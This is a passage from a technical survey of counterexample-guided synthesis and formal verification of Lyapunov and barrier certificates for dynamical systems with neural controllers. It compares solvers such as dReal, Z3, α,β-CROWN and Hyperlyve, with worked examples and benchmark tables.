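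At a corner, several inequalities have no slack, so V only just meets its conditions at the corresponding samples and may well fail at nearby states. The inequalities that the missing samples would have added also tend to shrink the feasible set from its edges inwards. In the two-state example, they raise the lower limit on c from 0 to 1, which rules out every value near the old limit but leaves the middle of the range valid. The other end of the range, c = 10, is also valid, but only because the upper limit was set high.

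Maximising γ reduces the risk but does not remove it. If the margin applies to the Lie derivative, the two samples require γ ≤ 2 and γ ≤ 2c. The largest possible γ is then 2, and every c from 1 to 10 attains it. A solver that stops at a corner may return c = 1, and that candidate fails because V' is zero at (1, 1). An interior-point method would return a value between 1 and 10.

A central candidate can still be wrong. If the first equation of the example were x₁' = −x₁ + 6x₂, the same two samples would leave the same range for c, but V would be valid only for c > 9, so c = 5 would fail. Even then, the counterexample to a central candidate removes a substantial part of the feasible set rather than a sliver at its edge. Cutting-plane methods rely on this to prove that the loop stops. Chen and colleagues therefore compute the analytic centre. Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025) do the same in *Certifying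 Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, after using a linear program to test whether any solution exists.

### Choosing a template

The candidate can also be a non-polynomial function. The inequalities stay linear as long as each unknown coefficient multiplies a fixed function of the state, because the Lie derivative is then linear in the same coefficients. Hsieh and colleagues give the example of a quadratic function of tanh(x₁), tanh(x₂) and so on. A neural network with unknown weights inside its tanh functions is not linear in those weights, so it needs a different kind of learner.

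The number of unknowns depends on the template and on the number n of state variables:

| Template | Unknowns | n = 2 | n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | n(n + 1)/2 | 3 | 21 |
| All terms of degree 2 to 4 | (n + 4)(n + 3)(n + 2)(n + 1)/24 − n − 1 | 12 | 203 |
| Quadratic in the present state and the next two | 3n(3n + 1)/2 | 21 | 171 |
| Piecewise linear with 30 pieces | 30n | 60 | 180 |

A larger template may contain a certificate where a smaller one has none, or certify more starting states, as the degree-four function did for the aircraft model of Packard and colleagues. But it also has more unknowns. With that model's four state variables, a quadratic template has 10, while one with all terms of degree two to four has 65. Each sampled state adds only two inequalities, so a larger template needs more samples to narrow the choice of coefficients much.

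For some systems no polynomial degree is high enough. *Counterexample-guided computation of polyhedral Lyapunov functions for hybrid systems* (Berger and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) describes a two-state system that spirals quickly inwards in the upper half of the plane and slowly outwards in the lower half. A trace that enters the lower half at distance r to the right of the origin leaves it about 1.03r to the left. Far from the origin, the term of highest degree dominates a polynomial V along the horizontal axis, and its degree must be even to keep V positive on both sides. V is therefore almost the same at r and −r, and larger at −1.03r than at r, so it rises along the trace. The system is still stable, because traces move inwards in the upper half by more than they move outwards in the lower half.

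A piecewise linear function can rise more steeply on one side than the other. Berger and Sankaranarayanan define V as the largest of several linear functions and give each sampled state its own piece. The learner's problem stays convex, but it grows with every counterexample. For this system, they started from four states and found a valid V after 27 rounds, with about 30 pieces and 60 unknowns.

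Fixing the number of pieces in advance keeps the template small, but the learner must then select which piece is largest at each sampled state. *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (2022) handles this with a tree of convex problems. With m pieces, each counterexample splits a problem into m new ones, one for each piece that could be largest at that state, so the tree can grow exponentially.

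Chen and colleagues add complexity differently. Their template is quadratic in the present state and the next k states together. They tested it on a system with two state variables under a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead and applies the first one. The controller is piecewise linear with 211 pieces, so a separate quadratic function on each piece would need at least 633 unknowns. The plain quadratic template has three unknowns, and the learner's inequalities had no solution after 4 rounds and 1.7 seconds. Adding the next state gave 10 unknowns, and the template failed after 7 rounds and 28 seconds. Adding one more state gave 21 unknowns and a valid V after 14 rounds, but the run took 73 minutes. Encoding the same controller differently for the verifier cut this to about 6 minutes, even though the run then needed 20 rounds, so most of the original time had gone into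 checking candidates rather than finding them.

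## How the solver checks a candidate, and what can replace it

Checking is also the main bottleneck when the certificate is a neural network, according to *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025).

### One formula for the whole closed loop

An SMT solver does not run the controller. It receives a list of equations and inequalities and looks for numbers that satisfy all of them. For the car with the single-neuron controller and the candidate V = d² + 2dθ + 1.8θ², the decrease query asks for values of d, θ and u such that

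|d| ≤ 5 and |θ| ≤ π/2 − ε

|d| > 1 or |θ| > π/16

u = tanh(5d + 7θ)

(2d + 2θ) sin θ − (2d + 3.6θ)u ≥ −10⁻⁶

The first two lines describe the domain without the initial set, and the third is the controller. The last line is the Lie derivative, where the two brackets are the gradient of V and the factors sin θ and −u are the dynamics.

A larger network adds one equation per neuron, with the trained weights as fixed numbers. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU neuron with input y and output z becomes the constraint (y ≥ 0 and z = y) or (y < 0 and z = 0). One part of the solver picks an alternative for every "or", and another checks whether the resulting equations and inequalities have a common solution.

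The formula becomes much harder if the certificate is itself a network, because the query needs its gradient. For a barrier with one hidden layer, B(x) = Σ aᵢ tanh(wᵢ · x + cᵢ), the chain rule gives

∇B(x) = Σ aᵢ (1 − tanh²(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)) wᵢ

Each further layer multiplies this by another matrix whose entries depend on the state, and the result is then multiplied by f(x).

### Shrinking and splitting boxes

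The solver dReal, which Tuncali and colleagues used, works with boxes of states instead of single states. Its method, interval constraint propagation, alternates between pruning, which cuts off parts of a box that cannot contain a solution, and branching, which splits a box in two when pruning makes no more progress.

The one-neuron system x' = x − 3 tanh(x) with V = x² is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose the query asks for a state with 0.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 2.9 at which

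V' = 2x(x − 3 tanh(x)) ≥ 0

For x between −2.9 and 2.9, 2x lies between −5.8 and 5.8, and the bracket lies between about −5.9 and 5.9. Their product could be positive or negative, so the solver splits the interval at zero.

In the right half, x is positive, so the bracket must not be negative, which means 3 tanh(x) ≤ x. Since x is at most 2.9, tanh(x) is at most 2.9/3 ≈ 0.967, so x ≤ 2.04. Repeating the argument with 2.04 in place of 2.9 gives x ≤ 0.83, then x ≤ 0.28, then x ≤ 0.095. But x must be at least 0.1, so the box is empty. The left half is empty by symmetry, so the solver returns "unsat".

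Pruning is not always this effective, because interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. On the box from 1 to 2.9, x lies between 1 and 2.9 and 3 tanh(x) between 2.28 and 2.98, so the computed range of x − 3 tanh(x) runs from −1.98 to 0.62. The true values lie between −1.30 and −0.08. Smaller boxes reduce this overestimate. Even without pruning, splitting at 1.95 and 2.425 gives three boxes on which the computed range is entirely negative.

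### Why "unsat" is exact and "δ-sat" is not

Solvers cannot decide many of these formulas exactly. Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao (2018) recall in *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* that no algorithm can decide every formula containing sines, and that even for polynomials the worst-case running time grows at least doubly exponentially. Gao, Avigad and Clarke showed in 2012 that the problem becomes decidable if the variables lie in bounded intervals and the solver may make a bounded error in one direction. If the functions are also quick to compute, a query of the kind used here is in NP, like Boolean satisfiability.

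The solver introduces error by relaxing every inequality g(x) ≥ 0 to g(x) ≥ −δ, where δ is a small positive number the user chooses. Every solution of the original formula also solves the relaxed one, so if the relaxed formula has no solution, neither does the original. An "unsat" answer is therefore exact, apart from any rounding errors or bugs in the solver. A "δ-sat" answer means only that the relaxed formula has a solution, so the state returned with it may be a false alarm.

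If the domain of the one-neuron system extends to x = 2.984, V' is about −0.004 at that edge. V decreases there, but with δ = 0.01 the solver may still return that state as a counterexample. V already satisfies the inequality this counterexample adds, so the next candidate may be the same function.

Kong and colleagues met this problem when they built the whole search, including the learner, into one solver. They strengthen the query before the solver relaxes it. For a Lyapunov function, the strengthened query would require a state with V' ≥ ε and use a tolerance δ' smaller than ε. Any state the solver returns then has V' ≥ ε − δ' > 0, so it is a genuine counterexample. An "unsat" result, however, shows only that V' is below ε everywhere. To get both proofs and reliable counterexamples, a loop can run both the ordinary and the strengthened query. If the ordinary query returns "δ-sat" and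 the strengthened one returns "unsat", the candidate is neither proved nor refuted, and the learner can use a larger margin.

### Trouble near the target

The worked example needed the condition |x| ≥ 0.1. Without it, pruning would keep shrinking the box by a factor of about three, from 0.095 to 0.032 to 0.011, and would never remove x = 0, where V' is zero. Excluding only that point would not help a solver with a tolerance, because V' is about −4x² near zero. With δ = 0.001, every state within 0.016 of the target satisfies the relaxed inequality.

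Every differentiable Lyapunov function has this problem, since both V and its gradient vanish at the target. The radius of the affected region shrinks only with the square root of the tolerance δ. In the example, reducing the radius from 0.016 to 0.0001 takes a δ of 4 × 10⁻⁸. Barrier certificates largely avoid the problem, because their condition on the motion applies only where B = 0, away from the target.

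The usual remedy is to exclude a small ball around the target from the query. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools and gives the radius that each excludes. Fossil and LyZNet, which both use dReal, exclude about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² respectively. A two-stage method that Li and others published in 2025 excludes about 0.1 on a rescaled domain. The paper's own tool, also called Hyperlyve, excludes 10⁻⁶.

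The proof then no longer shows that traces converge to the target. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) state the weaker guarantee using two level sets of V, with levels c₁ < c₂. Suppose that V decreases at a rate of at least κV, for some positive κ, wherever its value lies between c₁ and c₂, and that no trace can leave the domain from inside the larger set. Then every trace that starts in the larger set enters the smaller one in finite time and stays there.

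In 2019, Gao and others went further and proposed proof rules designed to tolerate numerical error. Their rule for stability uses two balls around the target. V must be at least α outside the larger ball and at most β inside the smaller one, with β < α. V' must also be below some fixed negative number everywhere in the domain outside the smaller ball. A trace that starts in the smaller ball can't leave the larger one, because V would have to rise from β to α in the space between them, where it always falls.

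For the one-neuron system, the radii could be 0.1 and 0.05. V = x² is then at least 0.01 outside the larger interval and at most 0.0025 inside the smaller one, and V' is below −0.005 between 0.05 and 2.9. These conditions all hold by margins larger than 0.001, so a solver with that tolerance can confirm them. The conclusion is weaker than ordinary stability because it doesn't cover distances below 0.05, but no condition depends on two quantities that approach zero together.

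### Exact solvers

The SMT solver Z3, which Ahmed and colleagues used as their verifier, needs no tolerance when the formula contains only polynomials. It represents a number such as √2 as the only root of a polynomial, here x² − 2, within a given interval. Its answers are therefore exact, and the query can exclude only the target instead of a ball around it. Ahmed and colleagues report that their loop handles models with up to 10 state variables in reasonable time.

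Z3's exact method works on a narrower range of systems. It does not cover a tanh controller or the sine in the car's dynamics, though other symbolic solvers accept some such functions. In the 2014 study by Kapinski and others, Mathematica took 7.7 seconds to confirm V = 100x₁² + 48x₁x₂ + 92x₂² for a damped pendulum whose equations contain a sine. Z3 can handle ReLU networks, because each neuron is linear on either side of zero, but every neuron adds a choice between two cases.

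### What makes a check slow

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, ran dReal and Z3 on barriers of increasing size for the same two-variable polynomial system. dReal took 0.36 seconds on a barrier with one hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons and 1.27 seconds on one with 32, but it had not finished after three hours on one with 64. Z3 finished only on a barrier with two layers of 10 neurons, where it took 16 seconds and dReal took 8.

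These limits are consistent with the steering study, where dReal checked a 1,000-neuron controller in under a minute, because the network there was only the controller and V was a quadratic function with a simple gradient. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the network was the certificate, so its gradient entered the query too. The number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to solving time unless one knows where in the formula they occur.

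The number of state variables matters more, because the number of boxes, like the number of points in a grid, grows exponentially with it. On a system with eight state variables, neither solver finished within three hours, although the barrier had only eight neurons. Zhang and colleagues' own method, which treats each affine piece of the barrier separately, also slows down as dimension increases. For barriers with two layers of 64 neurons, it took 32 seconds on the two-variable system and more than three hours on a three-variable one. They conclude that dimension plays the largest role.

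A larger domain means more boxes, and often a wider range of values for V' within each. Yarbrough and colleagues tested this on the system

x₁' = −x₁ + x₁x₂, x₂' = −x₂

which is stable but has no polynomial Lyapunov function valid on the whole plane. Fossil found and proved a certificate in 12 seconds when both variables ranged from −10 to 10. When the range of x₁ was ten times as wide, it reached the one-hour limit. These times cover whole runs of the loop, so the larger domain may have made the search harder as well as the check. LyZNet, which certifies a region that it finds for itself, took 225 seconds on the smaller domain and 175 on the larger one.

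### Mixed-integer programs

If everything in the query is piecewise linear, an optimiser can replace the SMT solver. Suppose the input y of a ReLU neuron is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Four inequalities and one variable a, which must be 0 or 1, describe its output z exactly:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z ≤ ua, z ≤ y − l(1 − a)

The constraints force z = y if a = 1 and z = 0 if a = 0. A mixed-integer program then maximises the violation of the certificate's condition over all states and all settings of these variables. If no state violates the condition, the certificate is valid. Otherwise the optimiser returns the state with the worst violation. Chen and colleagues used this kind of check, with a quadratic objective, for their piecewise linear controller.

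The method suits discrete-time systems, where the condition compares V at two successive states and remains piecewise linear if V and the dynamics are. In continuous time, the condition contains the product of the gradient of V and f(x). Sines and tanh neurons have to be approximated by linear pieces, and the proof has to account for the approximation error. Li and colleagues consider mixed-integer methods suitable mainly for relatively shallow ReLU-type networks, and Vertovec and colleagues report that these methods scale poorly with network size.

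### Linear bounds in place of intervals

Bound propagation also covers the domain with boxes but computes tighter bounds on each. For every nonlinear operation, it finds one straight line that lies below the function throughout the box and another that lies above it. It then combines these lines through the whole formula into a linear bound on V' in terms of the state.

On the box from 1 to 2.9, where interval arithmetic could not settle the sign of x − 3 tanh(x), one line is enough. The curve of tanh bends downwards there, so it lies above the straight line through its endpoints:

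tanh(x) ≥ 0.762 + 0.122(x − 1)

Substituting this line gives x − 3 tanh(x) ≤ 0.633x − 1.918, which is at most −0.08 on the box. The bound is negative, so the box needs no splitting. Interval arithmetic failed because it combined the largest x with the smallest tanh(x), which do not occur at the same state. The linear bound avoids this by keeping x as a variable, so both terms use the same value of x.

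The best-known tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN. Li and colleagues explain that it represents the dynamics, the controller and the certificate as a single computation graph, a network of elementary operations such as additions, products and sines. For continuous-time systems, it extends the graph with operations that compute the gradient of V. The α refers to the slopes of the bounding lines, which the tool can adjust to tighten the result. For a ReLU neuron whose input may have either sign, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The β refers to multipliers that the tool uses when it splits on the two cases of a neuron instead of splitting the box.

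A check has three stages. First, a gradient-based search looks for a violation from many starting points at once, and the check ends if it finds one. Otherwise, the tool computes bounds for the whole domain. If these are inconclusive, it uses branch and bound, which splits the domain into smaller boxes and discards each box once its bound proves the condition. It can cut a box along its longest side or, often more effectively, along the side where the linear bound changes most. A graphics processor handles tens of thousands of boxes at once, whereas SMT solvers make little use of such hardware.

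The tool accepts only boxes as domains, but a stability proof concerns a level set. Li and colleagues therefore require that, at every state in the box, V decreases at the required rate, is greater than c₂, or is less than c₁. A separate condition on the faces of the box ensures that no trace leaves through them. The tool also offers an interface with the same commands as dReal, so engineers with existing dReal scripts need to change only the import line.

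Vertovec and colleagues compared their bound-propagation method with dReal on the same barrier networks, which were made of tanh neurons. On two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, their method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds, so their method was more than 300 times faster on both. On two other networks, dReal reached its time limit. Their method took 25 seconds on the first, which also had two layers of 64 neurons, and 145 seconds on the second, which had layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. Their method used a modest graphics card.

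It was slower on another barrier with two layers of 64 neurons, which took 36 minutes and about three million regions. Most of the small regions lay where the barrier or the condition on the motion was close to zero. A certificate with a larger margin is therefore faster to check as well as more robust.

### One affine piece at a time

Hyperlyve, which Yarbrough and colleagues presented in November 2026, is designed for certificates made of ReLU neurons. The states at which a given neuron switches on or off form a boundary, and these boundaries divide the domain into regions with straight sides. Within each region the certificate V is affine: it equals a fixed list of slopes times the state, plus a constant. The gradient is that list of slopes, so f is the only nonlinear part of V'.

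The function V = |x₁| + c|x₂| shows how this works. Four ReLU neurons can represent it, and its regions are the four quadrants. Take the system x₁' = −x₁ + 2x₂, x₂' = −x₂ on the square where both variables lie between −1 and 1. In the upper right quadrant the gradient is (1, c), so

V' = −x₁ + (2 − c)x₂

This expression is linear, so it is largest at a corner of the region. For c = 1 it equals +1 at the corner (0, 1), which is a counterexample. For c = 3 it equals −1, −1 and −2 at the three corners other than the target. In the upper left quadrant V' is x₁ − 5x₂, which is also negative at every corner except the target. The two lower quadrants are mirror images, so V = |x₁| + 3|x₂| passes the check.

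For nonlinear dynamics, checking the corners of each region is still enough to determine whether V is positive, but not whether it decreases. Hyperlyve therefore applies linear bounds and branching within each region. It finds the regions by starting from one and crossing each side into the neighbouring regions until it has visited them all. Different processor cores handle different parts of the domain.

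The gradient jumps where two regions meet. This causes little trouble for a fixed controller with smooth dynamics, because a trace that leaves an edge usually moves into a neighbouring region, where the check applies. The jump matters when the proof only has to show that some suitable command exists at each state. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the regions on the two sides of a corner need opposite commands. Each region passes the check on its own, but at the corner no command keeps the state in the safe set, so their method also checks where regions meet.

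Yarbrough and colleagues had Hyperlyve and two general network verifiers check the same valid certificates. The general verifiers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, had come first and second in the 2026 international competition for such tools. All three tools left out the region within a radius of 10⁻⁶ around the target. Times are in seconds, and a dash means the tool did not finish within an hour.

| System | State variables | Neurons per layer of V | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
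|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system, x₁ up to 10 | 2 | 8, 8 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Same system, x₁ up to 100 | 2 | 16, 16 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 8, 8 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | 24, 24 | 32.7 | 8.4 | 11.7 |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | 14, 14, 14 | – | – | 143.2 |
| Epidemic model | 3 | 8, 8, 8 | 13.4 | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Epidemic model | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 15.5 | – | 3.2 |
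| Epidemic model | 5 | 8, 8, 8 | 139.7 | – | 3.2 |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 8, 8, 8 | 21.8 | – | 3.4 |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | 8, 8, 8 | – | – | 3.2 to 3.3 |

Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor, while α,β-CROWN used a data-centre graphics card. The comparison favours Hyperlyve in one respect, because it uses the kind of certificate Hyperlyve was built for. It does not cover smooth certificates, which Hyperlyve cannot check.

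The ten-variable result is limited evidence of progress on learned controllers, because the epidemic model has no controller and its certificate has only 107 regions in the ten-variable case, compared with 10,868 for the Lorenz system. The largest closed loop with a neural controller in these tests is the robot arm, with four state variables and a controller of four layers of 64 neurons. Its complete run, including training and all the rejected candidates, took 53 minutes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the largest case was a barrier with three layers of 32 neurons for a spacecraft with six state variables. The check had to examine more than 207,000 combinations of active neurons and took almost four hours.

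Yarbrough and colleagues also prove that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network is positive everywhere except at the target, and co-NP-complete to decide whether a positive one decreases along the motion. An invalid certificate can therefore always be refuted by a short proof, in this case a single counterexample, but unless NP equals co-NP, some valid certificates have no short proof of validity. Checking positivity becomes easy if the corners of all the regions are given, so the difficulty there lies in finding the regions. Checking the decrease can be hard even within one region, because maximising a quadratic function over a region with straight sides is hard. These results concern the worst case as problems grow, so particular systems may still have fast checks, but it is unlikely that any tool will be fast on all systems.

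### What comes back from a failed check

When a check fails, the loop needs a counterexample to simulate from, and some methods do not supply one. Sum-of-squares optimisation proves the condition by finding a decomposition, but if it finds none, it does not return a state that violates the condition. Kapinski and others note in the 2014 study that it was the only checking technology they considered that gives no counterexamples. When it fails, they suggest changing the template or adding random simulations.

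Bound propagation alone has the same weakness. A bound that is not negative may mean that V rises somewhere in the box, or only that the bound is loose. α,β-CROWN therefore returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Only "falsified" comes with a violating state, which the tool finds by gradient-based search, and "unknown" means that time ran out. Vertovec and colleagues compute both upper and lower bounds. If the bounds prove that the condition fails at some state in a region, that state is a genuine counterexample. If they prove neither success nor failure, the method splits the region.

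The choice of tool hardly matters for poor candidates. On an early candidate for the Lorenz system, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Hyperlyve all found a violation in about 2 seconds. Hyperlyve then checked the remaining regions and had found 221 counterexamples after 12 seconds, one for each region where the candidate failed.

The tools differ more when violations are rare. On a late candidate for the robot arm, only one region contained a violation. Hyperlyve found the violation in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck had found nothing after an hour.

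## Turning a counterexample into new simulations and constraints

A solver can take from seconds to most of an hour to find a counterexample, so it matters how much the learner learns from each one. The learner can use the returned state x* to add a single new constraint, start a new simulation, or find other violations nearby.

The two-state system x₁' = −x₁ + 2x₂, x₂' = −x₂ allows an exact comparison. With the template V = x₁² + cx₂², the Lie derivative is

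V' = −2(x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + cx₂²)

and V is valid exactly when c > 1. Suppose the learner proposes c = 0.5 and the solver returns x* = (1.6, 1), where V' is +0.28.

### The violated condition at x*

The simplest option is to add the violated condition at x* to the linear program, as in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2017). Here the condition is 2.56 − 3.2 + c > 0, or c > 0.64. It excludes the failed candidate and every other c up to 0.64, and requires one evaluation of f.

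With more coefficients, the new constraint is a flat boundary through the set of remaining candidates, and it removes every candidate on one side. *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations* (2018) notes that how much this removes depends on which counterexample the verifier returns and which candidate the learner proposed. Proposing a central candidate helps, but the choice of counterexample depends on the solver.

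Ahmed and colleagues use no simulations and constrain the candidate only at counterexamples. Each counterexample adds two inequalities, one for V and one for V'. They ran the loop on 100 random linear systems of each size from 3 to 10 state variables, starting from a candidate that was negative everywhere except at the target. With the commercial optimiser as learner, the average number of rounds rose with system size from 3 to about 18. A quadratic template for ten state variables has 55 unknowns, so a typical run of that size ended with fewer inequalities than unknowns. The averages exclude runs that exceeded three minutes, including five of the 100 runs on the largest systems.

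A bad candidate has infinitely many counterexamples, and some are much less useful than others. Ahmed and colleagues give the example

x₁' = −x₁ − 1.5x₁²x₂³, x₂' = −x₂³ + 0.5x₁³x₂²

For V = ax₁² + bx₂², the Lie derivative contains the term (b − 3a)x₁³x₂³, which dominates far from the target unless b = 3a. As a candidate's b/a gets closer to 3, its counterexamples lie further out, and Z3 returned one near (−755,145, 1/8). The squares of these two numbers are the coefficients of a and b in the condition V > 0. They differ by a factor of more than 10¹³, while the optimiser's guidelines recommend a factor below 10⁹. After 99 counterexamples, b/a had reached 2.997 and the optimiser reported that the problem had no solution. When Z3, which calculates exactly, was used as the learner instead, the loop found a valid V in two rounds.

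### A trace through x*

Simulating from the counterexample x*, as Tuncali and colleagues do, yields a constraint for every time step, including steps at states the solver has not examined.

How much this helps depends on where the trace goes. In the example, the ratio x₁/x₂ grows by 2 per unit of time, and the requirement on c is strictest where the ratio is 1. A simulation from (1.6, 1) moves away from that ratio, so with steps of 0.1 it requires only c > 0.51, weaker than the single condition at x*. If the solver had returned (0.4, 1), where V' is also +0.28, the trace would have passed through the critical ratio and required c > 0.987.

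Simulating backwards as well as forwards removes this dependence on luck. *Simulation Based Computation of Certificates for Safety of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Ratschan, 2017) does this for barrier certificates. If a candidate B fails to decrease at a state on its boundary, the simulation runs in both directions from that state. It runs forwards from an initial state where B is positive, and backwards from an unsafe state where B is negative. In these last two cases the state alone refutes B, but the trace also refutes other candidates, such as those that are negative at the initial state but positive later on the trace.

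Ratschan keeps only the two ends of each simulation and requires B to be positive at the start or negative at the end. This excludes any B that a trace crosses in the wrong direction, and it needs no Lie derivative. But a linear program can't handle the "or", and the solver that replaces it can be slow. For a system with nine state variables, computing the only candidate took 1,341 seconds, while the search for counterexamples took 20 seconds.

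Whichever way the simulation runs, the loop should discard the parts of a trace where the condition does not apply. For example, a barrier built from a level set needs V to decrease only in the region between the initial and unsafe states. A constraint from outside that region could exclude a valid certificate.

### More violations from the same query

Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020) point out in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* that getting further counterexamples from a solver takes a lot of computation, because the loop has to add the condition x ≠ x* and rerun the whole query for each new state. They instead scatter random points around x*, because a continuous function that violates a condition at one state probably violates it nearby too. From each point they then follow the gradient towards larger violations. *A General Framework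 for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) describes a similar step in the second version of the tool Fossil.

The scattered points don't all have to be violations, because any state in the domain gives a correct constraint, though perhaps a redundant one.

The table compares these options for the counterexample (1.6, 1). The last row assumes that both variables lie between −2 and 2. The worst violation in that domain is at (2, 2), where the ratio is 1.

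| What the learner adds | Resulting requirement | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Condition at x* | c > 0.64 | One evaluation of f |
| Forward trace, steps of 0.1 | c > 0.51 | One simulation |
| Trace in both directions, steps of 0.1 | c > 0.987 | Two simulations |
| Conditions at random points within 0.1 of x* | c > 0.82 at best | One evaluation of f per point |
| Condition at the worst violation | c > 1 | A local optimisation |

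The worst violation gives the exact requirement here, but the size of V' can mislead a search. V' is four times as large at (2, 2) as at (1, 1), although both states give the same constraint on c. Ratschan therefore divides V', the Lie derivative, by the lengths of the gradient and of f(x). The result depends only on the angle at which the motion crosses the level set, so a state does not count as a worse violation just because the system moves faster there.

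Peruffo and colleagues solved seven of their eight benchmarks in one or two rounds and the other in eight. These results do not isolate the effect of the extra points, because the method also used a new training procedure and a few hundred initial samples.

Yarbrough and colleagues instead use one Hyperlyve counterexample from each region of the domain where a condition fails. Before training resumes, a local optimiser takes each state where V fails to decrease and moves it to the worst violation the optimiser can find. The learner keeps all earlier counterexamples and adds a fresh set of samples each round.

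A full sweep is most useful early in a run, when violations are widespread. For an early candidate on the robot arm, Hyperlyve found its first counterexample after 2.4 seconds and all 545 after 136 seconds. For the late candidate with a single violation, Hyperlyve took another 112 seconds to check the remaining regions after finding it. Near the end of a run, the loop could stop at the first counterexample and lose little.

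### Searching by simulation before calling the solver

The loop can also save time by calling the solver less often. In the 2014 study by Kapinski and others, each candidate first goes to a falsifier, an optimiser that varies a simulation's starting state to look for a trace along which V fails to decrease. If it finds one, the trace supplies new constraints and the linear program runs again. The solver checks only candidates for which the falsifier finds no violation.

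Early candidates tend to fail over large parts of the domain, so a few simulations can reveal the failures. Only the solver can confirm that a candidate is valid. If it finds a counterexample instead, the loop returns to the linear program.

Kapinski and others tried the design on six case studies. For an engine controller, the search used 258,078 simulation points and the solver took 1,157 seconds (about 19 minutes). For such a system, a loop that sent every candidate to the solver could spend many minutes on functions that a simulation would have refuted.

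Researchers disagree about whether this design is an instance of CEGIS, though the label doesn't affect soundness. Ahmed and colleagues say it is not, although the 2014 study calls its traces counterexamples. Ratschan writes that one can interpret it as a continuous version of CEGIS.

Ratschan takes the separation further by running the rigorous check only after the search for counterexamples has ended. The search runs a local optimiser from 16 starting points for each candidate. The pendulum example took ten rounds, with about 8 seconds spent looking for counterexamples and 1 second computing candidates. All eight final candidates in the study passed the rigorous check, which took at most 0.41 seconds. The systems had no neural controllers and their certificates were linear or quadratic, so these checks were much easier than the one for the engine controller.

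Other tools save time in the same way within a single check. Yarbrough and colleagues start a quick local search at the centre of each region and begin branching only if it finds no violation. Peruffo and colleagues check the initial and unsafe sets first, because the condition on the motion is slow to check. If B has the wrong sign somewhere in either set, they skip that condition and return the counterexample immediately.

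### A counterexample that changes nothing

A loop that learns only from traces can get stuck. The solver rejects a candidate, the loop simulates from the counterexample, and the new constraints still allow the same candidate. This happens because V can rise and fall again between successive states on a trace.

The two-state system has the exact solution

x₁(t) = (x₁(0) + 2t·x₂(0))e⁻ᵗ

x₂(t) = x₂(0)e⁻ᵗ

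Consider a start at (r, 1), where V is r² + c. After a step of length h, V is e⁻²ʰ((r + 2h)² + c). Without a margin, the trace constraint requires the second value to be smaller than the first. Multiplying by e²ʰ and collecting the terms in c gives

c(e²ʰ − 1) > (r + 2h)² − r²e²ʰ

The right side depends on the starting state. It is largest at r = 2h/(e²ʰ − 1), where it equals 4h²e²ʰ/(e²ʰ − 1). The strictest constraint that any start can produce is therefore

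c > 4h²e²ʰ/(e²ʰ − 1)² = (h/sinh h)²

where sinh h = (eʰ − e⁻ʰ)/2. As with the Lie derivative, starts of the form (r, 1) cover every case that constrains c.

For h = 0.1, the bound is 0.9967, so the invalid candidate c = 0.998 meets the trace constraints from every possible start. The solver correctly rejects it because V' = +0.004 at (1, 1). This violation is real, unlike the false counterexamples that a solver's tolerance can produce.

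Simulating from (1, 1) does not reveal the problem because V rises only between recorded points. It starts at 1.998, rises to about 1.99806 within 0.022 units of time, and then falls to about 1.996 by the end of the first step. The new constraint is c > 0.987, which the candidate already satisfies. If the linear program returns the same solution for the same feasible set, the SMT solver can return the same state, and the loop repeats until it reaches its maximum number of rounds. The run is then inconclusive, although a valid V exists in the template.

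A learner that picks central candidates would avoid the stall here, while one that favors small coefficients would immediately pick the invalid values just above 0.9967. A falsifier that compares V only at successive simulated states would also fail to detect that these values are invalid, so it would pass c = 0.998 on to the solver.

Tuncali and colleagues describe adding constraints only from the new trace after a counterexample, so their procedure could in principle stall like this. There is no sign of stalling in their results, where the average number of rounds never exceeded three.

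### Ways out of the stall

A shorter time step brings the trace constraints closer to the true condition. With steps of 0.03, the trace from (1, 1) requires c > 0.9988, which excludes 0.998. But sinh h > h for every positive h, so the bound (h/sinh h)² stays below 1, at about 1 − h²/3 for short steps. Halving the step cuts the gap to a quarter but doubles the number of constraints. The loop can still stall on a value inside the gap.

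Ratschan fits the length of the simulation to the violation by continuing in each direction only while the candidate's value keeps rising along the motion. The constraint then compares the candidate's values at the two ends. For barriers, Ratschan proves that a short enough segment through a state where the condition on the motion fails always refutes the candidate, while a longer segment may not.

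The same rule eliminates the Lyapunov candidate c = 0.998. V rises while x₁/x₂ is between 0.955 and 1.045, a segment that lasts about 0.045 time units. Requiring V to be lower at the end of this segment than at its start gives c > 0.9993. A learner that always picks the smallest permitted c would then propose a value just above 0.9993, and the next segment would be shorter. Each round reduces the distance from c to 1 by a factor of about three, but the loop does not reach a valid value.

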